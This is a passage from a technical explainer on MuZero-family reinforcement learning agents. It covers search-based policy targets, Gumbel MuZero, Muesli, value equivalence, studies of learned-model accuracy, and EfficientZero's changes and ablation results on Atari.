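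Grill and colleagues prove that each simulation goes to an action whose share of visits is at or below its share in the exact solution, which is why the visit shares converge to that solution. If the exact solution stayed constant during the search, no action's share of visits could differ from its exact share by more than (|𝒜| − 1)/(|𝒜| + N). With 50 simulations, this limit is 2 percentage points for two actions and 25 for the 18 actions of Atari. With 800 simulations and the 362 moves of Go, it is 31. These are worst cases, and real searches may come much closer to the exact solution, although that solution changes during the search as the estimates of Q change.

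The row for 10 simulations shows that a short search can find that B is worth 0.9 without making enough visits for the counts to reflect this. Visit counts are also coarse in a short search, since five simulations can only produce shares in steps of 20%. An action that the search never tried gets a count of zero, whatever its value.

To test whether this matters, Grill and colleagues modified a scaled-down MuZero to use the exact solution instead of visit counts when searching, acting and learning. In *Ms. Pac-Man* with 5 simulations per move, the modified agent learned faster and reached a significantly higher score, mainly because it had better training targets. With about 24 or more simulations, the two agents scored similarly. In a simulated running task, the modified agent scored 644 and MuZero 533, but their scores on three other control tasks differed by at most 16 points. So the main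 problem is using visit counts from short searches as training targets, and longer searches largely remove it.

### Gumbel MuZero

*Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) shows with a small example how a short search can make a policy worse. Three actions have true values of 0, 0 and 1, and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Following the policy gives an average value of 0.2. A search that tries only the two most probable actions and takes the better one always gives 0. If the search's choice then becomes the training target, the network learns to avoid the only good action.

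Their agent, Gumbel MuZero, draws its candidates at random instead. For each action, it adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to the policy network's logit, the unnormalised logarithm of the action's probability. Taking the action with the highest total is equivalent to drawing one action at random from the policy, and taking the n actions with the highest totals is equivalent to drawing n without replacement. In the example, two draws without replacement include the good action 49% of the time, compared with 36% for two draws with replacement, which can pick the same action twice.

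After the search, the agent chooses the candidate with the highest value of

$$g(a) + \text{logit}(a) + \sigma(q(a))$$

where g(a) is the same random number as before, q(a) is the action's value according to the search, and σ is any increasing function. Without a search, the agent would take the candidate with the highest g(a) + logit(a), which is a plain draw from its policy. Because g and the logits stay the same, the search can only replace this action with one of higher value. On average, then, the agent does at least as well as its policy. In the example, its expected return rises from 0.2 to about 0.49, because the σ that Danihelka and colleagues use is steep enough for the good action to win almost every time it is a candidate.

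This guarantee holds only if the action values are correct. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) also lists reliable value estimates and correct backups among its assumptions. The method removes the error caused by too little search, but not errors caused by a wrong model. In the earlier case where the model predicts 0.9 for B and the true return is 0.1, Gumbel MuZero with two simulations would nearly always choose B and receive about 0.1, while the policy alone would have received 0.26.

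When Gumbel MuZero has more simulations than candidate actions, it divides the simulations among the candidates by Sequential Halving, which drops the worse half of the candidates after each round. *Deep reinforcement learning uncovers processes for separating azeotropic mixtures without prior knowledge* (2023), which applies the method to chemical engineering, gives the figures for 200 simulations and 16 candidates. Successive rounds have 16, 8, 4 and 2 candidates, and each candidate receives 3, 6, 12 and 28 simulations respectively, so the last two receive 49 each in total. Danihelka and colleagues chose this method because trying a bad action in simulation doesn't reduce the agent's reward, which depends only on the action it finally chooses. MuZero's own rule comes from a problem in which every trial earns or loses something.

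Visit counts make poor training targets under this scheme, since most actions receive none and the schedule fixes many of the others. As *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* explains, the target therefore comes from action values. Every action that the search tried keeps its estimated value, and every other action receives the value network's estimate for the situation as a whole. From these completed values q̂, the agent computes the target

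$$\pi'(a) \propto P(a)\,\exp\big(\sigma(\hat q(a))\big)$$

Suppose the search in the three-action example tried only the two worthless actions. The third action then gets the estimated value of the whole situation, 0.2. With σ(q) = 2q, which is gentler than the function in the real agent, the third action's probability in the target rises from 0.20 to 0.27. The network becomes more likely to try the untested action because the tested ones turned out worse than estimated. A target based on visit counts would have given the untested action a probability of zero.

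Danihelka and colleagues trained agents on 9×9 Go with 2, 4, 16, 32 and 200 simulations per move. A 9×9 board offers up to 82 moves, counting a pass, so 2 simulations cover only a tiny fraction of them. They report that Gumbel MuZero significantly improves on earlier agents with few simulations and matches the best results with many, in chess and Atari as well as Go. They ran each setting only twice, and they gave every agent 800 simulations per move in the evaluation games. The ratings therefore measure how well networks trained on tiny searches can guide a large one, not how strong an agent is when it plays with 2 simulations.

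### Training on *Ms. Pac-Man*

In 2019, Schrittwieser and colleagues tested whether search improved MuZero's training. They kept the network size and amount of training the same but replaced the loss with that of Q-learning, a model-free method that learns the value of each action directly from rewards and its own estimates of the value of later states. This version had a single output for action values instead of separate outputs for policy and value, and it used no search in training or play. On *Ms. Pac-Man*, it reached the same final score as R2D2, the leading model-free agent of the time, but it learned more slowly than MuZero and finished with a much lower score.

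Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that search gives the network a stronger learning signal than Q-learning's targets, which are noisy and biased. That is plausible, but the Q-learning agent in the experiment also lacked a policy output, didn't have to predict search results five steps ahead, and played its test games without search. Any of these could explain part of the difference in performance, so the result is better evidence for MuZero's training method as a whole than for search in particular.

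A second experiment varied only the number of simulations during training and gave every agent 50 in the test games. MuZero learned to play *Ms. Pac-Man* effectively with six simulations per move, too few to try all eight possible actions. One likely explanation is that training combines the results of many short searches. The random noise in the priors leads the program to try different actions in similar situations, and the network can learn from all of them.

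More simulations during training produced significantly higher scores. Every agent was tested under the same conditions, so the difference must come from what the networks learned. This is better evidence than the comparison with Q-learning that search improves training, at least in this one game. It also fits Hamrick and colleagues' broader finding that planning is most useful for computing learning targets and generating data.

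### Muesli

If search mainly helps the networks learn, a cheaper way of computing targets might do as well. Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues (2021), in *Muesli*, built an agent to separate the benefits of a model from the cost of deep search. Muesli learns a model much like MuZero's, which predicts rewards, values and policies over five imagined steps. But it chooses each action directly from its policy network, and in training it looks only one step ahead. For every action, it adds the predicted reward to the discounted value of the next latent state:

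$$\hat q(s,a) = \hat r_1(s,a) + \gamma\,\hat v_1(s,a)$$

The difference between this figure and the value of the current state is the action's advantage. Muesli uses it to compute an improved policy:

$$\pi_{\text{CMPO}}(a|s) \propto \pi_{\text{prior}}(a|s)\,\exp\big(\text{clip}(\widehat{\text{adv}}(s,a), -1, 1)\big)$$

The clip function limits advantages to the range from −1 to 1, so no update target can move more than 46% of the total probability from one set of actions to another. In the two-action example, A has an advantage of −0.12 and B has one of 0.48. The target raises B's probability from 0.20 to 0.31, whereas the search of 50 simulations raised it to 0.80. This calculation omits a rescaling of advantages that Muesli also applies. Muesli combines the target with a policy gradient, a standard model-free update that makes an action more likely if the return after it was better than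 expected.

Across 57 Atari games with 200 million frames of experience, Muesli had a median human-normalised score of 1,041%, and a 2021 version of MuZero Reanalyze had 1,047%. Both figures have a standard error of 40 points from two training runs. The two agents used very similar networks and reused old experience to the same extent. Muesli therefore reached MuZero's level on Atari without planning at decision time or deep search in training.

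Muesli's model still contributed a lot to its score. When Hessel and colleagues trained the model to predict only one step ahead, the score fell, even though the agent never looks further than that. The score fell more when the model was not trained to predict future policies. The model shares its first layers with the policy network, so learning to predict several steps ahead appears to give the policy network a better representation of the game. Some of the apparent benefit of planning in MuZero may therefore come from training the model that planning requires.

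With a smaller network, an agent using MuZero's kind of search did worse than Muesli, but improved when Hessel and colleagues limited the search depth. They suggest that a small network's model may be too inaccurate for deep search. The equal scores with larger networks show that an agent doesn't need deep search to reach this level on Atari. They don't prove that search adds nothing to MuZero, since Muesli has a different update rule that makes up for the lack of search.

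The result was different in 9×9 Go, where deep search still helped. Muesli won about 75% of its games against Pachi, a conventional Go program running 10,000 simulations per move, but an agent that trained and played with 150 simulations of MuZero's search did better. Adding search to the trained Muesli only for the test games closed part of the gap, so at least some of the benefit of search arose during play.

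### Copying the answer and repeating the search

In amortised search, the agent runs many searches during training so that it can do without them later. MuZero's value network amortises search too, since its training targets in Atari include the values that search computed at later time steps. But a network can match the results of a search without following the same steps.

In Go, one search of 800 simulations calls the dynamics function up to 800 times. Each call passes through 16 blocks of layers, for a total of up to 12,800 blocks. Without search, the network produces a policy for the same position using only the 16 blocks of the representation function and the few layers of the prediction function. These are too few layers to carry out the same search, so the network might instead run a much shorter look-ahead or only recognise familiar patterns.

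The loss doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, because its policy term only compares the network's output with the search policy. In the maze with the chest on the right, a network that turns right at every fork and a network that works out the value of each path would have the same policy loss. Their outputs would differ if the chest were on the left, but the loss can only reflect this if such mazes occur in training.

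Varied training makes simple patterns less successful. If the chest can appear on either side, the network could still learn to turn toward it. But that rule fails when walls block the direct route, and a network that accounts for the walls will match the search more often. Training can therefore favour internal look-ahead if nothing simpler predicts the search results well enough. Even then, a low policy loss would only show that the network's outputs match those results. To find out how the network produces them, researchers have to test it in unfamiliar situations or examine its activations, as they have done with Sokoban agents that have no search routine.

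## How accurate the learned model is

MuZero learns its model from the games it plays, but its search also relies on the model's predictions for actions the agent has rarely or never taken. Those predictions only have to be right about the aspects of the environment that affect the comparison between actions. Researchers use the idea of value equivalence to define those aspects.

### Value equivalence

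*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* starts from the Bellman operator, which turns one value estimate v into another by looking one step ahead under a policy π:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S')\,\right]$$

Here A is the action that π picks in state s, and S′ is the next state. For a policy that turns right in the maze with the coin and the chest, this is the one-step calculation that gave the fork a value of 8.1. A model has its own operator, which uses its predicted rewards and next states. The model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions 𝒱, if both operators give the same result for every policy in Π and every function in 𝒱.

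If the walls of the maze change colour at random after every step, a model with plain grey walls is still value equivalent to the maze for all policies that ignore colour and all functions that depend only on the agent's cell. Adding a function that is 1 when the walls are red and 0 otherwise rules out the grey model, because any model that gets this function right has to predict colours. Each added policy or function can rule out more models, and only an exact copy of the environment is value equivalent for all policies and all functions.

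"The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning" (2020) tested models that were too small to copy their environment exactly. In three simple environments, models trained for value equivalence led to better policies than models trained to predict the next state, especially when capacity was most limited.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, removed the need to choose functions. A model is properly value equivalent for a set of policies if each of those policies has the same value in the model as in the environment, in every state:

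$$\tilde v_\pi(s) = v_\pi(s) \quad \text{for all } s \text{ and all } \pi \in \Pi$$

Many models can meet this condition even when Π contains every policy. In a grid of four connected rooms, one such model let the agent move diagonally, which the real environment forbids. Its errors balanced out, so every policy still had its correct value. Deterministic policies always take the same action in the same state. Grimm and colleagues prove that if a model is properly value equivalent for all deterministic policies, the best policy in the model is also best in the environment.

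The guarantee can fail if even one policy is missing from the set. Suppose an agent has only tried moving left in every cell of the maze. This policy has a value of 1 at the fork, 0.9 in the first corridor cell and 0.81 in the second. A model in which the chest is empty predicts exactly these values, so it is properly value equivalent for the policy the agent has tried. But the policy of always moving right is worth 8.1 at the fork in the real maze and 0 in the model. A search with this model will recommend the coin, however many simulations it runs. Checking every policy is impractical, since a maze with 20 cells and 4 directions has over a trillion deterministic policies.

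### What MuZero's loss guarantees

MuZero's training covers few of these policies. Grimm and colleagues show that a simplified version of its loss puts an upper limit on the model's error, but only for the policy that generated the data. In their proof, they replace MuZero's probability outputs with single numbers, treat the search values as equal to the value network's estimates, and assume that the value network's largest error is at most a fixed multiple of its typical error.

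The limit is loose as well. It has the form

$$(\text{value equivalence error})^2 \le C \times \text{loss}$$

where C depends on the discount factor, the number of imagined steps and the length of the n-step return. With MuZero's Atari settings of 0.997, 5 and 10, C comes to more than 4,700, so a loss of 0.01 is compatible with an error of almost 7. The proof explains why reducing the loss tends to push the model in the right direction, but it can't tell us how accurate a trained model is.

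Grimm and colleagues also tried to widen the set of policies by storing earlier versions of the agent's policy and value function and training the model to predict those values too. Across 57 Atari games, with 500 million frames of experience, this improved the median score by a small but significant amount. The gain fits the theory, though the method doesn't address policies the agent has yet to discover.

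Chance raises the separate question of whether minimising a loss like MuZero's always leads to a correct model. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*. They prove that it can for a deterministic model, which is what the original MuZero learns, even if the environment is random. Suppose a room contains a prize worth 1 on 60% of visits and nothing on the rest. The model can represent the room by a single latent state with a value of 0.6. However, the proof covers only one step, so it doesn't rule out the error described earlier, in which a deterministic model learns that "enter, then grab" always earns the prize.

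The loss becomes unreliable when the model draws its outcomes at random. Training then compares an imagined outcome with a real outcome drawn separately, which adds the variance of the model's own predictions to the average loss:

$$\text{average loss} = \big(\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}[V(\hat x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p}[V(x)]\big)^2 + \text{Var}_{\hat p}\big(V(\hat x)\big) + \text{constant}$$

Here x̂ is the imagined outcome and x the real one. Suppose training can change only how often the model predicts the prize. If it predicts the prize at the correct frequency of 60%, the first term is 0 and the variance is 0.24. If it always predicts the prize, the first term is 0.16 and the variance is 0. The loss is therefore lower for the wrong model, which overestimates the room's value.

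Even a perfect random model can lead to wrong values. During training, an imagined room with a prize is often paired with a real visit that had none, or the reverse. This pulls the values of both imagined rooms toward 0.6, when they should be 1 and 0. Voelcker and colleagues correct the first error by drawing at least two imagined outcomes, estimating the variance from them and subtracting it. For the second, they recommend training the value function with a separate, standard loss. They found that random models with corrected losses can improve performance, depending on the environment. They note that Stochastic MuZero uses a random model without adapting the loss, but its strong results in backgammon suggest that any resulting bias did little harm there.

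### Prediction errors in trained agents

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023, revised 2024) measures how close trained models come to value equivalence. The experiments used 30 agents trained to balance a pole on a moving cart (Cart Pole), 30 trained to land a spacecraft in a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, and 20 trained on Breakout, the Atari game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Cart Pole and Breakout were also deterministic, so the bias that Voelcker and colleagues found cannot explain the models' errors.

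For a sequence of h actions, He and colleagues define the value prediction error as the gap between the discounted rewards that the actions really earn and those that the model predicts:

$$\left|\;\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} \;-\; \sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k u_t^k\;\right|$$

Here r is the real reward and u is the predicted one. The measure doesn't use the value network, so it tests only the representation and dynamics functions. Suppose the maze model predicts rewards of 0, 0 and 8 on the way to the chest, when the real rewards are 0, 0 and 10. The error is 0 over two steps and 0.81 × 2 = 1.62 over three. To evaluate a policy, He and colleagues average the differences over the action sequences that the policy would produce, so overestimates and underestimates can cancel out.

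Each model was first tested on the policy that had generated its training data. The errors were close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily as the horizon lengthened to the number of steps used in training, which was 10 in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout. The models were therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy whose data they were trained on.

He and colleagues then tested every possible action sequence from individual states, using sequences of 8 actions in Cart Pole and 4 in the other two environments. They ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. The model's error was larger for less likely sequences in all three environments and at every stage of training they examined. The pattern became clearer later in training, possibly because the agents had become more consistent in their choices and so had less experience of the alternatives.

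Most action sequences that an agent is unlikely to choose are bad, so it may not need accurate predictions for them. Accuracy matters more for better policies that the agent hasn't learned yet. He and colleagues therefore used saved copies of each agent to test whether a model from one stage of training could evaluate the same agent's policy from another stage. Every model was most accurate for the policy of its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later policies. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because different policies earn similar rewards over only 5 steps. With a horizon of 50 steps, the errors were much larger everywhere, but the overall pattern was the same.

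Even a longer search with an early MuZero model therefore can't reliably identify the policy that the agent will eventually learn. But the agent can still learn in small steps. A search finds a slightly better policy close to the current one, the agent follows it, and the new experience makes the model more accurate for that policy. This would explain how MuZero can become strong with a model that is only accurate near its current behaviour. It also means that the agent needs new experience at each step, which limits how much planning can reduce the total experience it needs.

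### Search with and without the policy prior

He and colleagues then tested how much these errors matter for search. They ran the same tree search with the learned model and with the true one, using either the policy prior or equal priors for all actions. They call the version with equal priors free search. To isolate the model's contribution, they also removed the value network and had the search estimate each new node's value by playing random actions in the model, for up to 16 steps in Cart Pole, 128 in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout.

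| Environment | Free search with the learned model | Search with the learned model and policy prior |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Partly successful after some training, but far worse than with the true model | Better than the policy network alone, given enough simulations |
| Lunar Lander | Fails completely | Better than the policy network alone, given enough simulations |
| Breakout | Fails completely | Improves with more simulations, but no better than the policy network alone |

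Where search with the learned model did improve on the policy network, the gain was much smaller than with the true model. The searches were otherwise identical, so errors in the learned model must explain the difference.

The test is harder for the model than ordinary play. Random actions tend to produce the unlikely sequences that the model predicts badly, and the 128 steps in Lunar Lander are far more than the 10 it was trained to predict. With the value network in place, He and colleagues' agents did substantially better with search than without it in all three environments. The failure of free search is good evidence that the model can't replace the real environment, but it exaggerates how much the model's errors hurt a complete MuZero agent.

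The policy prior seems to protect the search from some of these errors. It saves time, as it does in AlphaZero, and also directs the search toward actions that the agent often takes, for which the model is more accurate. In Cart Pole, after 2,000 training steps, He and colleagues found that the search stayed closer to the agent's usual choices with the policy prior than with equal priors, and that the model's errors along the simulated paths were smaller. They report this direct check only for that environment and point in training. Results from Lunar Lander also suggest that the prior protects the search, because removing it harmed the search much more with the learned model than with the true one. Breakout did not show this difference.

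This protection can also exclude good actions. In the earlier example with two actions, a very low prior kept a short search from trying action B at all. That prevents a mistake if the model overrates B, but makes the agent miss the better action if the model is right about B. The prior doesn't indicate which case applies, because it reflects how often past searches favoured an action and contains no separate estimate of the model's accuracy.

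He and colleagues speculate that MuZero may succeed less because it plans with the model than because the model helps the network represent values and policies. The Muesli results fit this idea, since that agent benefited from learning to predict several steps ahead without ever searching that far. But He and colleagues did not test the idea, and their agents were small. In Cart Pole the latent state had 8 numbers, compared with 9,216 in DeepMind's Atari agent. They also did not test board games, where accurate look-ahead is likely to matter most. They warn that their conclusions may not apply to agents with additional training losses, such as EfficientZero's consistency loss.

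### Looking inside the latent states

Researchers have examined latent states directly, because a wrong reward prediction doesn't reveal what the model has represented badly. In *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021), de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues did this for Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The true state is two numbers, the car's position and speed, but the agent's latent state had four, which the researchers projected into three dimensions to visualize them.

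The network had recovered much of the true state, although nothing in its training required this, but it had distorted the distances between states. It placed two states with similar positions and speeds far apart if the car needs a long series of moves to get from one to the other, and it grouped states with similar values together. This arrangement should make values easier to predict.

De Vries and colleagues then traced one successful run through the latent space in two ways. They encoded every real observation with the representation function h. They also encoded only the first observation and used the dynamics function g to compute the later states from the run's actions. The two paths diverged and often ended up in entirely different regions. MuZero's loss allows this because it never compares latent states with each other. The prediction function f can learn to make correct predictions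 in both regions, but it then has to learn about the same situation twice, and what it learns from real observations may not carry over to imagined states.

Despite this, the models could guide the agent for some time without new information. The researchers "blindfolded" agents by showing them the real state only once every so many steps. All versions still solved Mountain Car when they saw it every 10 steps, although their models were trained to predict only 3 steps ahead. One version, with an added loss that pulled imagined latent states toward encoded ones, succeeded even with 200 steps between observations. These results come from a single run. They are consistent with He and colleagues' findings, because a blindfolded agent mostly follows its own policy, for which the model is most accurate.

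The added loss also made agents learn Mountain Car faster, though all versions reached the same final score. It made no clear difference in Cart Pole, where standard MuZero solved the task in about 75% of cases, while a version of AlphaZero with the true model solved it every time. Having to learn the model made the agent less reliable even in this very simple environment.

### Errors that planning can absorb

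Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, extended this work to 9×9 Go, Gomoku (where players try to get five stones in a row) and the Atari games *Breakout*, *Ms. Pac-Man* and *Pong*. They trained each agent together with a decoder, a network that turns a latent state back into a board or screen. Adding the decoder changed playing strength only moderately and in no consistent direction. The score with the decoder was higher in *Ms. Pac-Man* (4,529 versus 3,733) but lower in *Breakout* (359 versus 383).

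In Go and Gomoku, the decoded boards stayed accurate for a few imagined moves but were blurred after 20. The decoded Atari screens were less accurate. In *Breakout*, the ball was missing even from screens decoded directly from real observations, although the latent state may have contained the ball's position and the decoder may have failed to extract it. Over whole games, the decoded board positions roughly followed the real game even when the model had imagined every move from the start. The Atari screens did so only when the model imagined no more than five steps, the number used in training. Errors were generally larger for positions from early in training, which the final agent rarely reaches.

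The Gomoku search trees contained many impossible positions, including some with a stone on an occupied point and some in which play continued after a player had won. The decoded boards for these positions were blurred, but their values were often still correct. Guei and colleagues ran the model for up to 100 steps past the end of 500 games, and the predicted result stayed accurate for about the first 10 steps. This suggests that DeepMind's method of treating the end of a game as a permanent state works well enough for shallow searches.

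Guei and colleagues also suggest that MuZero is strong despite such errors because Q is an average over many imagined states, so errors in individual predictions can partly cancel. If four value estimates are off by +0.3, −0.2, −0.3 and +0.1, their average is off by 0.025. To test this, they took positions from real games and compared values from imagined latent states with values from encoded ones, averaging over 1, 15 or 30 successive steps. In Go and Gomoku, the search tree is typically 15 steps deep with 400 simulations and 30 steps deep with more than 10,000. They then tested how the agents played with different numbers of simulations.

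| Game | Value error when averaged over more steps | Play with far more than 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Go | Much lower | Stronger |
| Gomoku | Lower, and levels off at around 0.2 | Stronger |
| *Pong* | Unchanged, but does not keep growing | Unchanged, already at the best possible score |
| *Ms. Pac-Man* | Not tested | Weaker after thousands of simulations |
| *Breakout* | Not tested | Weaker after thousands of simulations |

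In *Pong*, the imagined values seem consistently too high or too low by a limited amount. Averaging can't remove this bias, but if it is about the same for every action, it doesn't change which action looks best.

Planning can average out errors in MuZero's model that point in different directions. Guei and colleagues conclude that it corrects the model's errors, but "corrects" is too strong, because the search receives no new information about the game and can't repair a latent state. Their theoretical argument depends mainly on the assumption that the average error shrinks as the search continues. This assumption fails when the model makes the same error on every simulation, as in the earlier example where it always overrates action B.

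He and colleagues found that the model is too inaccurate for free search, while Guei and colleagues found that MuZero plans well with an inaccurate model. These findings can both be true because the two groups tested different things. He and colleagues included action sequences that the agent would almost never choose, and in their search tests they removed the value network and sometimes the policy prior. Guei and colleagues measured errors along games that the agent played, and their searches kept both networks. Their standard of comparison was the network's own value for the real position, so their figures leave out any error in that value. In *Breakout*, the only environment both groups studied, the results are similar. He and colleagues could not beat the policy network by searching with the learned model, and Guei and colleagues saw performance fall when the search became very large.

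The more favourable results come from board games, which He and colleagues did not study. In DeepMind's 2019 comparison, MuZero played Go, chess and shogi at least as well as AlphaZero, which searched with perfect rules. So a thoroughly trained model was accurate enough in these games for a search that stays close to a strong policy. This comparison is better evidence of how much the model's errors weaken play in Go than Guei and colleagues' experiments, which did not include agents run with the true rules. The Atari agents in the later studies had far less training than DeepMind's, which scored about 50 times as high as Guei and colleagues' agent in *Ms. Pac-Man*. Some of the later agents' errors may therefore reflect limited training as much as the method.

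## What EfficientZero changes

Even the MuZero variant for limited experience used 200 million frames, or about 925 hours of play, to learn each Atari game. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced EfficientZero, which keeps MuZero's tree search but learns from about two hours of play.

Ye and colleagues tested EfficientZero on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games in which an agent may take 100,000 actions per game. Each action lasts four frames, so this is just under two hours of play. The human testers whose scores count as 100% had also practised for about two hours. Ye and colleagues' own version of MuZero Reanalyze had a mean score of 56.2% and a median of 22.7%. SPR, a model-free agent, did better, with 70.4% and 41.5%. EfficientZero reached 194.3% and 109.0%.

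### Too little signal for a model

MuZero's model learns from rewards, values and policies, which are poor training targets when experience is scarce. The reward is one number per step and is often zero. The value target depends partly on the value network's own estimates, which are still unreliable. The policy target comes from a search that uses the same partly trained model.

In the maze, an agent that has not yet reached the coin or the chest has received only rewards of 0. A model that gives every cell the same latent state would predict those rewards perfectly, but the agent could not distinguish between directions by searching with it. EfficientZero makes three changes to learn more from the same experience.

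### The consistency loss

After the agent takes action $a_t$, the next screen shows what the action really led to. EfficientZero uses this screen to train the dynamics function directly. The dynamics function predicts the next latent state, $\hat s_{t+1} = g(s_t, a_t)$, and the representation function encodes the actual next observation, $s_{t+1} = h(o_{t+1})$. The consistency loss is lowest when the two agree:

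$$l^{\text{cons}} = -\cos\Big(\text{sg}\big(P_1(s_{t+1})\big),\; P_2\big(P_1(\hat s_{t+1})\big)\Big)$$

P₁ and P₂ are small extra networks, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is 0.96, so the loss is −0.96. The loss is lowest, at −1, when both vectors point the same way. The program repeats the comparison over five imagined steps.

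Without some precaution, the networks could minimise this loss by encoding every screen identically. The symbol sg, for "stop gradient", means that training treats the encoded real screen as a fixed target and adjusts only the prediction. EfficientZero takes this technique from SimSiam, a method for learning image features without labels, where it helps prevent the same problem.

The latent state has 2,304 numbers, so each transition now gives the model far more information than a single reward does. The change also moves EfficientZero away from pure value equivalence, because its model has to predict more about the next screen than the rewards and values require, though it still doesn't have to redraw the screen. De Vries and colleagues had tried a similar loss in two simple environments, with mixed results, but Ye and colleagues found it critical in most games when the input is images and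 experience is scarce.

### The value prefix

MuZero predicts a reward for each imagined step, and the search adds these rewards up. Ye and colleagues use *Pong* to show why predicting the reward for each step is difficult. When the ball is heading past a paddle that isn't moving, the player will clearly lose the point, but it is hard to say at exactly which step.

Suppose that the point is lost at step 3, so the rewards over five steps are 0, 0, −1, 0, 0, and the model places the loss at step 4. Its reward predictions are wrong at two steps, even though its total is right. The search needs only the total. EfficientZero therefore predicts the running sum, called the value prefix:

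$$\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\gamma^i r_{t+i} = f(s_t, \hat s_{t+1}, \dots, \hat s_{t+k-1})$$

Here f is an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from one latent state to the next. It takes the sequence of latent states along a branch and outputs the sum of discounted rewards so far. Ignoring the discount, the correct prefixes in the *Pong* example are 0, 0, −1, −1, −1. A model that is one step late predicts 0, 0, 0, −1, −1 and is wrong at only one step. To get an action's value, the search adds the discounted value of the last latent state to the prefix.

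Ye and colleagues compared the two methods on a fixed set of 100,000 steps from a half-trained *Pong* agent. Predicting each reward separately gave lower error on the training data, but the value prefix gave much lower error on new data over five imagined steps. The model trained to predict separate rewards had apparently memorised the timing of individual points.

### Correcting old value targets

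An agent with little experience has to reuse old games, in which it played worse than it does now. Suppose that early in training the agent turned right at the fork in the maze, walked back and took the coin. Its recorded rewards are 0, 0 and 1, so with γ = 0.9 the three-step target for the fork's value is 0.81. The current agent would walk on to the chest, which makes the fork worth 8.1.

EfficientZero uses fewer recorded rewards as the data age, and runs a new search from the point where it stops using them:

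$$z_t = u_{t+1} + \gamma u_{t+2} + \cdots + \gamma^{l-1}u_{t+l} + \gamma^l \nu_{t+l}$$

As before, u is a recorded reward and ν is the search value, here computed with the latest networks. The number of recorded rewards, l, starts at 5 and falls by one for every 30,000 training steps since the agent played the game, to a minimum of 1. In the maze, a target with l = 1 is the reward of 0 for stepping into the corridor plus 0.9 times the search value there. If the search correctly estimates that value as 9, the target is 8.1.

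In the driving game *Up N Down*, this correction reduced the average error of the value targets from 0.657 to 0.569 for data from early in training and from 0.441 to 0.397 for the latest data. To separate the effect of the shorter horizon from that of the new search, Ye and colleagues tested eight games with the shorter horizon but with the value network's estimate in place of the search value. The score stayed within 7% of the full agent's in six games, but fell from 19.8 to 14.5 in *Pong* and from 1,321 to 876 in *Seaquest*. In most of these games, the benefit came mainly from relying less on old rewards.

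EfficientZero also limits how much the search stretches small differences between values. When it rescales them, it divides by at least 0.01, so if the values range from 0.500 to 0.501, the gap becomes 0.1 instead of 1. Its dynamics function has one block of layers, compared with 16 in MuZero's. An agent trains in about 7 hours on 4 GPUs.

### Scores and ablations

EfficientZero beat the human score in 14 of the 26 games. Its median was above the 96% that DQN, an early model-free agent, had reached with 500 times as much data. The mean depends heavily on *Breakout*, where EfficientZero scored 1,432% of the human result. Without that game, the mean would be about 145%. In *Private Eye*, the agent scored 97 points and the human scored 69,571.

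Ye and colleagues removed the changes one at a time to find out what each contributes. The table gives the overall results and the results for selected games.

| | Full agent | No consistency loss | No value prefix | No correction of old targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, 26 games | 194.3% | 88.1% | 148.2% | 147.5% |
| Median, 26 games | 109.0% | 34.0% | 55.2% | 83.6% |
| *Asterix* | 25,558 | 2,066 | 7,330 | 13,525 |
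| *Breakout* | 414 | 237 | 379 | 400 |
| *Pong* | 20.1 | −1.5 | 16.8 | 19.5 |
| *Q\*bert* | 13,782 | 5,341 | 6,360 | 13,638 |
| *Road Runner* | 17,751 | 2,700 | 3,010 | 9,856 |
| *Up N Down* | 17,264 | 3,040 | 7,656 | 4,897 |
| *Crazy Climber* | 83,940 | 75,550 | 106,090 | 70,681 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man* | 1,281 | 1,090 | 1,475 | 1,297 |
| *Alien* | 809 | 961 | 558 | 619 |

Removing the consistency loss hurts performance the most and lowers the score in 21 of the 26 games. Removing either of the other changes lowers the score in 20.

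The scores for single games are less reliable. Ye and colleagues ran some of the ablations with both 100,000 and 120,000 training steps. Without the consistency loss, the agent scored 12 in *Breakout* after 100,000 steps and 237 after 120,000. Without the correction of old targets, it scored 3,948 and 13,638 in *Q\*bert*. The extra training may explain part of this, but gaps this large make it risky to explain the result of any one game. For example, removing the value prefix more than halved the score in *Q\*bert* and lowered it by only 3 points in *Pong*, although Ye and colleagues say that the value prefix matters more in games with rare rewards, such as *Pong*, than in games with frequent ones, such as *Q\*bert*.

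### A better model or a better representation

The consistency loss may help so much because it makes the dynamics function more accurate, so that the search compares actions better. Or it may teach the representation function to pick out what matters on the screen, which would improve the policy and value networks even if the agent never searched.

The consistency loss changes the model. Ye and colleagues froze trained agents and fitted decoders to turn their latent states back into screens. The decoders could redraw the current screen whether or not the agent had trained with the loss, but they could redraw the basic picture from imagined states up to five steps ahead only if it had. This doesn't prove that the higher scores come from better search, because MuZero can play well with latent states that no decoder can turn back into screens.

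An experiment could separate the two explanations by replacing the learned model in the search with the real Atari emulator, which can save a position and return to it. One agent would train with the consistency loss and one without. Both would search with the emulator during training as well as play, because a better model also gives the policy network better targets. The dynamics function would be used only to compute the losses. If the consistency loss helps mainly by making the search's model more accurate, the two agents should score about the same. If it helps mainly through the representation, most of the gap between their scores should remain.

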